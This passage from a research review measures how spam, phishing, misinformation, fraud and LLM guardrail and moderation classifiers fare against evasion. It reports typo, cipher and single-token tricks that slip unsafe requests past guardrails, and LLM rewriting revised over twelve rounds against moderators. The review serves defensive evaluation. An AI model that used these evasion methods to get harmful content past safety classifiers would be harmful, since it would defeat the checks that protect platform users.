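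Putting the words into grammatical sentences helped spam get past the filters in some positions but not in others. When the text was inserted after the first sentence, GPT-2 missed 32.8% of spam with the bare words and 49.8% with a full sentence. BERT's miss rate rose only from 34.5% to 37.7%.

Tang and Li also trained a model on one collection and tested it on undisguised messages from another. They call this a poisoning attack, although nobody had corrupted the training data. GPT-2 trained on mail from an academic linguistics list missed 32% of Enron spam, about as much as an Enron-trained GPT-2 missed when the eleven words followed the first sentence. Unfamiliar messages can therefore cause a filter to miss as much spam as deliberate disguise does, which makes it hard to interpret any test where the disguised messages also come from a new source.

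The last test by Hotoğlu and colleagues has this problem. They had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam emails and 500 ordinary ones to test the filters trained on Enron mail. DistilBERT classified 71% correctly, and the other five scored between 32% and 46%, worse than chance. Each of those five misclassified more than 90% of either the spam or the ordinary emails. A disguise would be expected to affect only the spam and, at worst, reduce the filter to chance. A score far below 50% suggests that the filters had learned patterns in Enron-era mail that no longer distinguish spam from ordinary email.

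### Phishing emails that a language model rewrote

A language model can reword an entire phishing email, which leaves no misspellings or stray words for the recipient to notice. The most striking figures for commercial filters come from Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They took 600 known phishing emails from a public archive and had GPT-4o rewrite them to avoid detection, once from an instruction alone and once with three worked examples as well. They sent the emails to Gmail test accounts and noted which reached the inbox. They also tried Proofpoint, a commercial product, SpamAssassin, a free one, and several models they had trained themselves. Out of 600 phishing emails, the filters missed these numbers:

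| Filter | Original emails | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

By these counts, the share that Gmail missed rose from 2% to 20%. The paper lists recall on the hardest set as 83% instead of the 80% these counts give, apparently because its table mixes up the counts for genuine and phishing mail. The table's "true positives" stay at 573 even when the phishing emails change, so they must be genuine messages.

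On a second collection of 400 financial scams, Gmail's misses rose from 4 to 49 with the instruction alone and to 51 with the worked examples added. Proofpoint's misses rose from 1 to 27 with the instruction alone, then fell to 24 with the examples.

The filters may have recognised some of the original emails, which had been public for years, so part of the drop in detection could come from the rewrites being unfamiliar. Gmail and Proofpoint may also have changed in the two years since the test. Even at face value, the results are milder than some later accounts suggest. Gmail still stopped four in five of the hardest rewrites, but *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites the study as a sign that traditional filters "fail against LLM-rephrased attacks".

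Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran a broader and more recent comparison of ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry, though Gmail and Proofpoint weren't among them. They scored each detector by its Matthews correlation, which reflects both misses and false alarms and is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on text from language models than on text by people. SecureNet, the best on human-written emails, scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on machine-written ones. However, the two kinds of email came from different collections, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the gap.

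A more controlled part of the study avoids that problem by starting from the same 1,600 phishing messages and varying only how they are rewritten, so any difference between the results must come from the rewriting. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, and 0.46 when a language model was free to rephrase. ScamLLM, another university detector, fell from 0.57 to 0.01, while SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the freely rephrased messages, those that the two best detectors missed were much less likely to mention a login or an account than those they caught, which suggests the detectors relied on such explicit cues.

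Detection also depends on which language model writes the phishing emails. When DeepSeek's model wrote them, SecureNet caught 7% and a detector based on XGBoost caught 88%. Their overall scores were nevertheless almost the same, about 0.20, so the XGBoost detector must also have flagged a great deal of genuine mail, and its catch rate alone overstates how well it worked.

### Misinformation and unsafe requests

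The problem is harder in moderation, because the classifier has to judge claims and intentions and can't rely on the typical vocabulary of a scam. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that tests classifiers on four such tasks: recognising articles from highly partisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and rumours on social media. Each task has between 400 and 416 texts to attack. An attacking program replaces characters or words until the classifier changes its answer.

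BODEGA's starting texts are fixed, but the test isn't purely static because the program can get the classifier's score after every attempt. Przybyła and colleagues record the number of attempts instead of limiting it, because real services differ so much in how many they allow.

BODEGA gives an attack credit only if it changes the classifier's decision, and more credit the closer the new text is to the old. Part of the closeness score is a simple count:

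character similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

Inserting the word "not" into a text of 100 characters takes four edits, including the space, which gives a similarity of 0.96 but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The benchmark therefore combines the edit count with a language model trained to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Attacks on Gemma, a large language model from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the much smaller BERT. Some of the measured weakness depends on test rules that favor the attacker. In the fact-checking task, the attacking program may alter the evidence as well as the claim, but the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which someone posting a falsehood on a social network usually can't rewrite at will.

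Language models that check what people ask a chatbot, known as guardrail models, face a similar task. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 13 of them guardrails and two of them set-ups of a general-purpose model. They used 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones. In one test they put a single typing error into each keyword, trying five kinds of error. The models missed the following numbers of unsafe requests:

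| Model | No errors | Range over the five kinds of error | Best kind chosen for each request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1 | 6–13 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 3 | 11–23 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 8 | 17–33 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28 | 34–43 | 48 |

Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of all guardrail model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, so its weaknesses probably affect many services. The figures are rough because they come from only 100 requests. If 20 pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

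IBM's models look far better than the rest, but Bassani and Sanchez found that these models also often flagged safe requests containing typing errors. The models seem to have partly learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. On a public service, this would penalise people who type badly or are still learning English.

Disguising keywords more heavily had a larger effect on Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed 30 requests when the attacker could choose the best method for each. Adding a single specially chosen token to a request made the 15 models misclassify it 44.5% of the time on average. Requests in simple ciphers reliably got past all of them. Many chatbots can decode such ciphers, so real systems have a crude form of the gap between chatbot and filter that the impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues depends on.

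Some harmful content is written to be evasive from the start, so it needs no later alteration. EVADE, a Chinese benchmark from 2025, collects online product listings that hint at forbidden claims, for example about losing weight or growing taller. Even leading language models often misjudged these listings. Normalisation can't help because there are no misspellings to undo, and there is no plainer original to compare the result with.

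### Larger and newer models

Larger models aren't reliably better at catching disguised text. Gemma was easier to fool than the smaller BERT. Among the guardrails, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model missed fewer than half as many misspelled requests as its 1-billion-parameter model, and Google's larger model did slightly better than its smaller one (48 misses against 56). But IBM's smaller models did at least as well as its larger ones.

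Afane and colleagues found equally uneven results for language models used as phishing detectors. Of 400 financial scams rewritten with examples, GPT-4 missed 35, naive Bayes missed 64, and Google's Gemini 1.5 missed 89. Naive Bayes had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on other emails from the same collections, but had not trained the language models this way.

Those language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. Toth and colleagues took 3,300 real emails, had a language model write six variants of each, and tested two detectors on all 23,100 emails. The detectors were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which is the newest detector in any of these tests. Qwen was less accurate on the variants, while Gemini's accuracy stayed level or rose by up to two percentage points. Given only the subject and body, Qwen mistook 1,190 phishing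 emails for genuine ones, and Gemini mistook 33. However, Gemini wrongly labeled 398 genuine emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen.

This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one by Afane and colleagues. The variants differed in length and in the organisations they mentioned, and they were meant to add variety, not to evade detection. Gemini 3.1's steady results show that it no longer depends on the exact wording of a phishing email, but not how well it would detect one worded to deceive it.

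The evidence is also older for some subjects than for others. The Gmail and Proofpoint figures and the BODEGA results are from 2024, and Gao and colleagues' work is from 2018. Chen and colleagues and Toth and colleagues provide more recent comparisons for phishing, but neither group retested the commercial filters. The spam studies are from 2025 but used older models. GPT-2 is now seven years old and tiny by current standards, so Tang and Li's results provide little evidence about the large language models that have since taken over part of moderation.

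### Whether the altered text still works

Few of these studies checked whether the altered messages still served their purpose. Hotoğlu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Some of their tests delete the words that make a message look like an advertisement, which may remove the sales pitch, and others insert so many random letters that some words become hard to recognise. Among the changes to words and letters, harsh ones like these reduced the filters' accuracy most. Replacing words with synonyms, which is more likely to preserve the message, reduced accuracy only slightly.

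Tang and Li didn't test their messages on readers either. They point out that the added words are most effective at the very start, which is also where a recipient is most likely to notice something strange and delete the email.

BODEGA's automatic score is an improvement, but an imperfect one. In one example that Przybyła and colleagues present as a good result, the attacking program tried 26 versions of a propaganda sentence and fooled the classifier by replacing one connecting word. The classifier had given the original sentence a 95% chance of being propaganda, but it gave the altered one a 55% chance of not being propaganda. The new word turns a concession into a reason, so the argument is slightly different, although the sentence is just as slanted. Przybyła and colleagues also examined some of the altered texts by hand.

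For indirect wording such as euphemism and metaphor, Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled versions of requests themselves because they found that automatic methods often changed what a request meant. Writing them manually is practical for 100 requests but would be slow for a much larger set.

Rewriting a phishing message may be the disguise that weakens the attack least. Afane and colleagues told the model to keep the original request, though they report no check that it did. They argue that a calm, professional message can be more convincing than an alarming one. Chen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report in which phishing operations that used AI got up to 54% of recipients to click, against about 12% for traditional campaigns. None of these tests used those messages, and the operations may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they chose their targets. If the comparison is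 even roughly right, rewriting, unlike padding, doesn't force the attacker to make a message less persuasive to get it delivered.

### What a fixed set can and can't measure

A fixed set lets researchers test every classifier on the same messages and lets others repeat the test. It can also isolate a cause. Chen and colleagues, for example, used 1,600 phishing messages to isolate the effect of the rewriting method. If an altered message gets past a classifier and still makes sense, the classifier has a real weakness.

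The reverse doesn't hold, because a sender whose message fails can try another version. The typing-error test gives an idea of how much this matters. No single kind of error got more than 13 of the 100 requests past Llama Guard 3 8B, but an attacker who could try all five would have succeeded with 20. If each kind had worked independently of the others, the expected number would have been

100 × [1 − (0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92)] ≈ 39

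The actual number is about half that, so the different errors tended to succeed on the same requests. Extra tries help an attacker, but less than simple multiplication would give. Only an adaptive test can measure how much they help, and it also lets the attacker learn from each refusal instead of just choosing among five ready-made versions.

Old test data can make a filter look better or worse than it is. Most public email collections date from before 2010, and a language model may have seen them in training. Toth and colleagues suspect this happened with Qwen, which did worse on private emails from 2026 than on public ones. The labels can also be wrong. One email labeled as phishing, which Gemini repeatedly did not classify as phishing, turned out to be a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

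Most of the tests also score text alone. Hotoğlu and colleagues even removed the links from their emails before training. Toth and colleagues tested the effect of adding the sender, links and attachment names. With these details, Gemini mistook 13 phishing emails for genuine ones instead of 33, and Qwen mistook 882 instead of 1,190, but both models let through more ordinary spam. The improvement on phishing may be overstated, because a language model had invented many of the details and the researchers allowed real company domains only in the emails that weren't phishing. None of these tests could reproduce the account signals that a live service also uses.

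The false-alarm rate is the hardest result to apply to a live service. In the test by Afane and colleagues, half of the emails were phishing, and Gmail flagged 27 of the 600 genuine ones, or 4.5%. Suppose that only 1% of 100,000 messages were phishing and Gmail performed as it did on the original emails. It would catch about 982 of the 1,000 phishing emails but wrongly flag about 4,455 genuine ones, so fewer than one in five flagged messages would be phishing. A mail service with that many false alarms would be close to unusable, so the test's genuine emails probably looked more suspicious to Gmail than its users' ordinary mail does. They were old newsletters and discussion posts, sent again from test accounts.

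## Tests in which the disguise is revised after each refusal

In adaptive tests, the attacker can change a blocked message and try again, as a real sender can. Classifiers usually do worse in these tests than in static ones, but how much worse depends on how many tries the attacker gets and how well the attacker uses them.

### What each extra try is worth

Suppose every altered version of a message has the same probability p of passing, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of k tries passes is

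1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 10%, meaning the classifier blocks nine versions out of ten, a sender has a 27% chance of getting at least one version through in three tries and a 72% chance in twelve.

As in the typing-error test on Llama Guard, real tries aren't independent, because some messages are harder to disguise than others. If half of all messages pass 20% of the time and the other half never pass, the average is still 10% per try, but only 47% of messages get through in twelve tries. Attackers who learn from refusals get through more often. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points after each refusal, at least one of three tries succeeds 39% of the time instead of 27%. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), an automated attacker fooled one misinformation detector 30% of the time when it could use all its past tries, 25% when it could use only the latest one, and 20% in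 a more basic version.

A live service can also cut the tries short by suspending the sender. If it does so with probability q after each refusal, and nothing else limits the number of tries, the sender's chance of ever getting through is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 10% and q at 30%, this comes to 27%, so the risk of suspension protects the service about as well as a limit of three tries. It protects much less if the sender can easily open another account.

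Repeated probing can also reveal an attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a study of image classifiers, tested a detector that records recent queries and checks them for signs of an attack. Patient attackers could still get past it, but it slowed them down, which gives operators time to respond.

### Twelve rounds against thirteen moderators

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a large adaptive test of thirteen LLM moderators. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, began with 5,002 real messages in Chinese. Each had got past moderation on a shopping, social media or local-services platform before users reported it. The messages are split about equally among five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion" (advertising that steers people to a contact outside the platform). Five professional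 moderators worked out what each message really meant and how its sender had disguised it.

Jian and colleagues sorted the messages into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 messages with similar meanings and disguises. A language model rewrote every message in a cluster using one shared strategy. The LLM moderator under test passed or blocked each rewrite and gave a short reason. The rewriting model then compared each rewrite with the original and rated from 1 to 5 how recognisable the harmful meaning still was. It used the verdicts and ratings to propose a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the same messages. The cycle ran for twelve rounds.

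A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and scored at least 3 for meaning.

For comparison, Jian and colleagues also gave the seven leading models the 5,002 messages without any rewriting:

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Attack success after twelve rounds, meaning preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 73.2% |
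| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The static and adaptive tests ranked the moderators in almost the same order, so the static test was a fair guide to which were stronger, but it poorly predicted how many messages a determined sender could get past them.

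The average rise of 42 percentage points includes whatever a single rewrite would have achieved without feedback, because the first column involves no rewriting. Jian and colleagues report that success climbed quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that a sender gets most of the benefit of revision from a few tries.

Every message in the collection had already gotten past a platform's moderation, so the collection is harder to detect than everyday harmful content. Neither column therefore shows what share of harmful posts these models would miss on an ordinary platform.

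### Which messages and which models

The leading models did best on abuse, where attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time on average. The figure was 78.0% for spam, 82.2% for traffic diversion, 89.8% for gambling and fraud, and 91.7% for pornography. Jian and colleagues link the high figures to subjects that are easy to discuss in coded or indirect language. An insult may be harder to disguise because much of its force depends on its wording.

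GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly identical overall scores but differ widely by type of content. GPT-5.5 missed 46.8% of the abuse, the lowest share among the seven models, but 97.7% of the gambling and fraud, the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the smallest share of gambling and fraud (71.2%) but 94.3% of the pornography. A platform choosing between the two would need to compare their scores on the content it most wants to stop.

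Average success exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. All messages in a cluster share a strategy, so a sender who finds one that works can reuse it for similar messages. But the paper's list of its ten most vulnerable clusters doesn't fit its other results. The highest success rate it gives for a pornography cluster is 88.0%, below the average for the whole category.

The remaining six moderators were three small open models, each tested in its original form and again after further training. Attacks on them succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. The smaller models were easier to fool here, whereas Przybyła and colleagues found that the larger model was often easier to fool on BODEGA. However, BODEGA compared a large model with a small classifier trained for the task, while *EvoHarmBench* compares language models of different sizes.

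The further training used 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, covering the same five categories. It hardly helped:

| Small model | Attack success before training, meaning preserved | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Training had larger effects within individual categories, but they partly cancelled out. It reduced the success rate of pornography attacks on Qwen3-4B from 98.6% to 79.0%, while spam, traffic diversion and gambling attacks became slightly more successful. Jian and colleagues conclude that training on past moderation data helps only a little against senders who keep revising their messages. That conclusion is reasonable for these three models, but the training set was small and the models weren't retrained between rounds. Lowd and Meek tested a different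 remedy, retraining their spam filters on the padded spam itself, and the filters recovered.

### Whether 80% is a lower bound

Jian and colleagues describe their success rates as conservative lower bounds on what people would consider a successful attack. They base this on a check in which people looked at 438 rewrites that had passed the moderators and decided whether each still conveyed the harmful intent:

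| Automatic judge | People found the harmful meaning intact | People found it lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning intact | 228 | 44 |
| Meaning lost | 128 | 38 |

The judge was right about 228 of the 272 rewrites it counted as successes, a precision of 83.8%. It wrongly accepted the other 44, but it also wrongly rejected 128 rewrites that people could still recognise as harmful, so it seems to undercount successes.

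But the researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites for the check. In the main results, high-scoring rewrites that passed the moderator make up 80.3% of the total, so mistakes among them matter far more than the table suggests. A corrected estimate for the leading models is

true success = 0.838 × 80.3% + 0.771 × u

Here 0.771 is the share of rejected rewrites that people still found harmful (128 of 166), and u is the share of all rewrites that the moderator passed but the judge rejected. Jian and colleagues don't report u, but it is at most 19.7%, because the counted successes make up the rest. The true success rate is therefore between 67% and 83%.

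The reported 80.3% is near the top of this range. It would be a lower bound only if u were at least 16.9%, which would mean that the moderators blocked fewer than 3% of all rewrites. The correction is rough because the human check pooled all thirteen models. The check also lists 272 high-scoring rewrites, although the described sampling allows for no more than 260. Even so, 67% is far above the 38% that the moderators missed without rewriting, so the main finding still holds.

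The standard for preserved meaning was also lenient. In the traffic diversion category, a score of 3 was enough, even if a reader would need considerable reasoning to recover the contact details. The judge also saw the original message beside the rewrite. Someone browsing a shopping site would see only the rewrite, and many such readers would probably not bother to decode it.

The test is conservative in one respect. Jian and colleagues measured how well the final shared strategy worked across a cluster, whereas a sender who cares about a single message can tailor the disguise to that message and needs only one version to pass in any round.

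Repeated revision tends to erode a text's meaning, so checking that the meaning survives matters more in later rounds. *iFlip* (2026) describes a program that edits ordinary texts, such as film reviews, until a classifier gives them a different label. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, and after the fourth the texts drifted from the originals faster. Some drift is natural in that task because the edits are meant to change the label, but a harmful message that drifts as far may no longer serve its purpose.

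### How capable the simulated attacker was

The success rates depend heavily on which language model does the rewriting. Jian and colleagues repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with two other models doing the rewriting, and success fell from 73.0% to 39.9% with one and to 12.3% with the other, GPT-5.5. In 79% of cases, GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning.

Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original messages. Twelve rounds with the first replacement model raised the attacker's success rate less than three percentage points above that, and with GPT-5.5 the rate was lower than for the original messages. The replacement models also took over as judge, so stricter scoring could explain part of the drop. Refusals by one company's model can protect another company's filter, but only against attackers who have no capable model that complies.

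In other respects the simulated attacker had advantages that most senders lack. It received the moderator's reason for each decision, whereas a platform may tell a sender only that it has removed the post. It also could not lose patience or be suspended. An average cluster has about 22 messages, so twelve rounds make about 260 tries per cluster and 60,000 per moderator. One person rewording one post would probably make far fewer than 260 tries, but Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of test messages to find a near-minimal disguise.

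A limit on tries also leaves a gap, even if a service suspends senders after their first refusal, because attackers can first refine their messages against a different moderator. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against each of three leading moderators and submitted them, unchanged, to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the moderator they were developed for.

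The moderators' instructions also affected the results. Jian and colleagues told them to block only on clear evidence and to pass doubtful items, to avoid harming ordinary users. For an LLM moderator, this works much like a high threshold for blocking. The instructions were the same in both tests, so they can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, but stricter ones might have lowered both figures.

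The test included no harmless messages, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms stricter instructions would cause. A moderator that blocked everything would have achieved a perfect score. The moderators also judged text alone, without account or sender signals.

Chinese offers ways of disguising words that other languages lack, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other languages or platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models than the ones tested, and these could be more or less resistant.

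### When the defenders revise too

The moderators in *EvoHarmBench* never changed in response to the attack, whereas *Build it Break it Repeat* (Thomas, Kasprzyk and colleagues, 2026) let both sides respond to each other. The study covered disinformation in social media posts that language models had written or reworded. Over five iterations, "builders" developed detectors and "breakers" transformed posts to get past them. The design adapts an earlier framework called "Build it, Break it, Fix it".

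The best breaking technique combined different kinds of automatic rewording and made the detector change its answer on 95% of the posts. The best detector averaged 72.68% accuracy on the breakers' most robust set of attacks. A strong baseline, a small language model trained for the task, scored 15 percentage points lower, or about 58%.

These two results probably come from different pairings of attack and detector, since a detector that changed its answer on 95% of posts would be unlikely to get 73% right. They suggest that defenders can regain much of the accuracy they lose to attacks if they know what the attacks look like. The recovery was far from complete, because the best detector still got more than a quarter of its decisions wrong.

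The 95% also isn't directly comparable with the 80.3% in *EvoHarmBench*, because a label flip rate counts changed answers whether or not the meaning survived. If a rewording turns a false claim into a true one, the detector is right to change its answer. Thomas and colleagues report that their best technique preserved the meaning of the original posts, but they warn that this kind of test may need a separate check for transformations that altered the claim.

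### Results with a small query budget

A filter's weakness is only theoretical if exploiting it takes more queries than an ordinary account holder could make. BODEGA set no limit on queries. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion later tested misinformation classifiers with a limit meant to be realistic for a social media platform, in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*.

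Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found that with only three tries they could produce harmful text that people recognised more than 86% of the time and that thirteen widely used moderation systems detected less than 1% of the time. Suspending a sender after the fourth refusal would not stop such an attack.

Revision doesn't always make such a large difference. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests a detector for instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. In one set of tests, none of the attacks succeeded when they were fixed in advance, but 8% succeeded when the attacker could adapt them. The attacker's task was harder than getting a post published, because the agent also had to carry out the hidden instruction. Even so, a service that relied on the result for fixed attacks would have expected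 complete protection.

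## Tests on models that score transactions for fraud

A fraudster can change less about a payment than a sender can change about a message. A fraud model receives each payment as a row of fields, and the bank or payment company fills in many of them itself. Researchers who test such a model therefore have to decide which altered records could really occur. In one recent test, changing that decision raised the number of successful attacks on the same model from fewer than four to almost three thousand.

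### What a fraudster can change

Altered text has to keep its meaning for a reader, but no one reads an ordinary payment. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraudulent payment of 200 dollars from an Android phone. It makes little sense to ask whether switching to an iPhone is too small a change to notice. Raising the amount to 2,000 dollars is a large change, but it suits the thief if the payment goes through. The relevant questions are whether the thief can make the change, what it costs, and how much the payment then brings in. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators look only at the few payments that the software ranks as most suspicious. A payment can therefore look odd and still escape notice if the model passes it.

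A thief with a stolen card also faces limits that a spammer doesn't. The thief can choose the amount of a payment, and knows details such as the card's brand but can't change them. The thief also usually can't see the card's past purchases, which the model uses to judge whether a new one is typical. Practice is difficult too, because every test of a stolen card is a real payment, and a refusal may get the card blocked.

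The fields also have to agree with one another. For a loan with equal monthly payments, the instalment follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

instalment = amount × r × (1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. Suppose a tester changes the instalment to 300, leaves the other fields alone, and finds that the model now rates the loan as safe. The record is invalid because no loan on those terms has that instalment, and the lender could reject it before scoring it. The test therefore doesn't show that a borrower could get past the model. A borrower who wants an instalment of 300 has to change the loan itself, for example by borrowing about 9,030 instead of 10,000, and the model might still rate that loan as risky.

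Categories such as card type cause a similar problem. Many models store card type as a set of columns, one per type, with a 1 in the right column and 0 in the others. A program that makes small changes to these numbers can easily produce a card with 0.9 in the Visa column and 0.1 in the Mastercard column, which matches no real card.

### Scores for rare events

Fraud is rarer than most of the harmful content in the earlier tests. It made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, or 4.2 billion euros, according to the European Union's banking regulator (EBA, 2025). At such low rates, a model's accuracy can stay high even when an attack succeeds. In *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), altering fraudulent card payments reduced the share of fraud that the model caught from 92% to 56%, while its accuracy stayed at 99%.

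PR-AUC instead measures how well the model ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. For example, a model might rank 1,000 payments from most to least suspicious, with the only two frauds in first and tenth place. The share of payments that are fraudulent is then 1 in 1 down to the first fraud and 2 in 10 down to the second. The average of these two shares, 0.6, is a common estimate of PR-AUC. If an attack pushes the frauds down to places 50 and 100, the estimate falls to 0.02.

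A random ranking gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive cases, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains. A score of 0.3 is therefore modest if 20% of cases are positive and very good if 0.2% are, so scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common belief that PR-AUC is always better than AUROC when positive cases are rare. PR-AUC still suits fraud detection, because a bank can investigate only the highest-scoring transactions.

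### One attack under four sets of rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how much the results depend on the treatment of invalid records. (A different benchmark from the same month, by Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, tests AI agents that deal with bank customers.) They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Positive cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
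| CCFD | 284,807 | Fraud in card payments | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | Fraud in online payments | 3.5% |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | Fraud in simulated card payments | 0.6% |
| LCLD (Lending Club) | 1,340,968 | Default on a loan | 20.0% |

Zeng and colleagues included the loans because their fields follow explicit rules, such as the instalment formula, and because it is fairly clear which fields the borrower controls. But default isn't the same as fraud, since many people who default applied honestly and later couldn't pay. The loan results are therefore evidence of how far applicants could improve a risk score, and only indirect evidence about stolen cards.

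The three model families were a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and logistic regression. The main attack was white-box and used the neural network's gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each field. XGBoost's decision trees have no gradients, so Zeng and colleagues relied mainly on a black-box attack for XGBoost and the ensemble.

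The white-box attack on the neural network ran under four protocols. The first sets no constraints, so the attack can alter any field in any way within its budget. The second runs the same attack and then discards invalid records. The third builds the constraints in by repairing the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment, and continuing from the repaired version. The fourth also freezes the fields an attacker couldn't change in practice, such as a credit bureau's records.

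The numbers of valid successes, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | Filtering afterwards | Constraints built in | Constraints and field limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loans, the attack found hundreds of times as many valid successes within the same budget once it had to keep the instalment consistent. Without that requirement, it was not designed to produce valid records, so only filtering its results would have made the model look almost immune. CCFD has no figures here because its publishers replaced most of its fields with anonymous combinations, so nobody can write rules for what counts as valid.

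Zeng and colleagues tested on a fiftieth of each dataset, which for the loan data is about 26,800 loans, so the 2,832.3 successes amount to roughly a tenth of the loans tested. This can't be read as an attack success rate, because they counted every changed decision as a success, in either direction. Some of these may be good loans that the model now rated as likely defaults, which doesn't help a dishonest borrower.

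*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) treats invalid records more leniently. Its tool gives a successful attack less weight the less plausible the altered record is, but never reduces the weight to zero. That may suit the paper's own example, detecting network intrusions, but zero seems the right weight for a loan whose instalment contradicts its other fields.

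### Why field limits helped the attack on loans and crippled it on payments

Field limits take options away from the attacker, so it is surprising that valid successes on the loans rose from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. The published shares make it possible to work out what happened. With constraints alone, 73% of the changed decisions on the loans came from valid records, so the attack must have changed about

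2,071 / 0.732 ≈ 2,830

decisions in all. With field limits it changed 2,832, and every one came from a valid record. The limits hardly affected how many decisions the attack could change. They stopped it from altering fields outside the borrower's control, and some of those alterations had probably broken other rules, such as the one that a person can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

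On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 changed decisions with constraints alone (93.7 / 0.474), fewer than half of them from valid records. Adding field limits cuts the total, including invalid records, to 4.3. Most of the changes that had moved the model's score were in fields that a fraudster can't alter.

The PR-AUC of the undefended neural network fits this explanation:

| Dataset | No attack | No constraints | Constraints built in | Constraints and field limits |
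| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | not tested | not tested |

Limiting the attacker to realistic fields did nothing to protect the loan model but restored most of the IEEE-CIS model's performance. The loan model's score of 0.105 is below the 0.2 that a random ranking would get, so the attack had partly reversed its ranking.

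A model is exposed to the extent that it relies on fields the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured this reliance by blanking out all of those fields. The accuracy of a model that detects automated Twitter accounts fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so its operator could ignore the changeable fields and be safe from changes to them. On IEEE-CIS, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. On a set of home loans, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing, so a lender can't just discard what applicants report about themselves.

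### A budget in standard deviations and a budget in dollars

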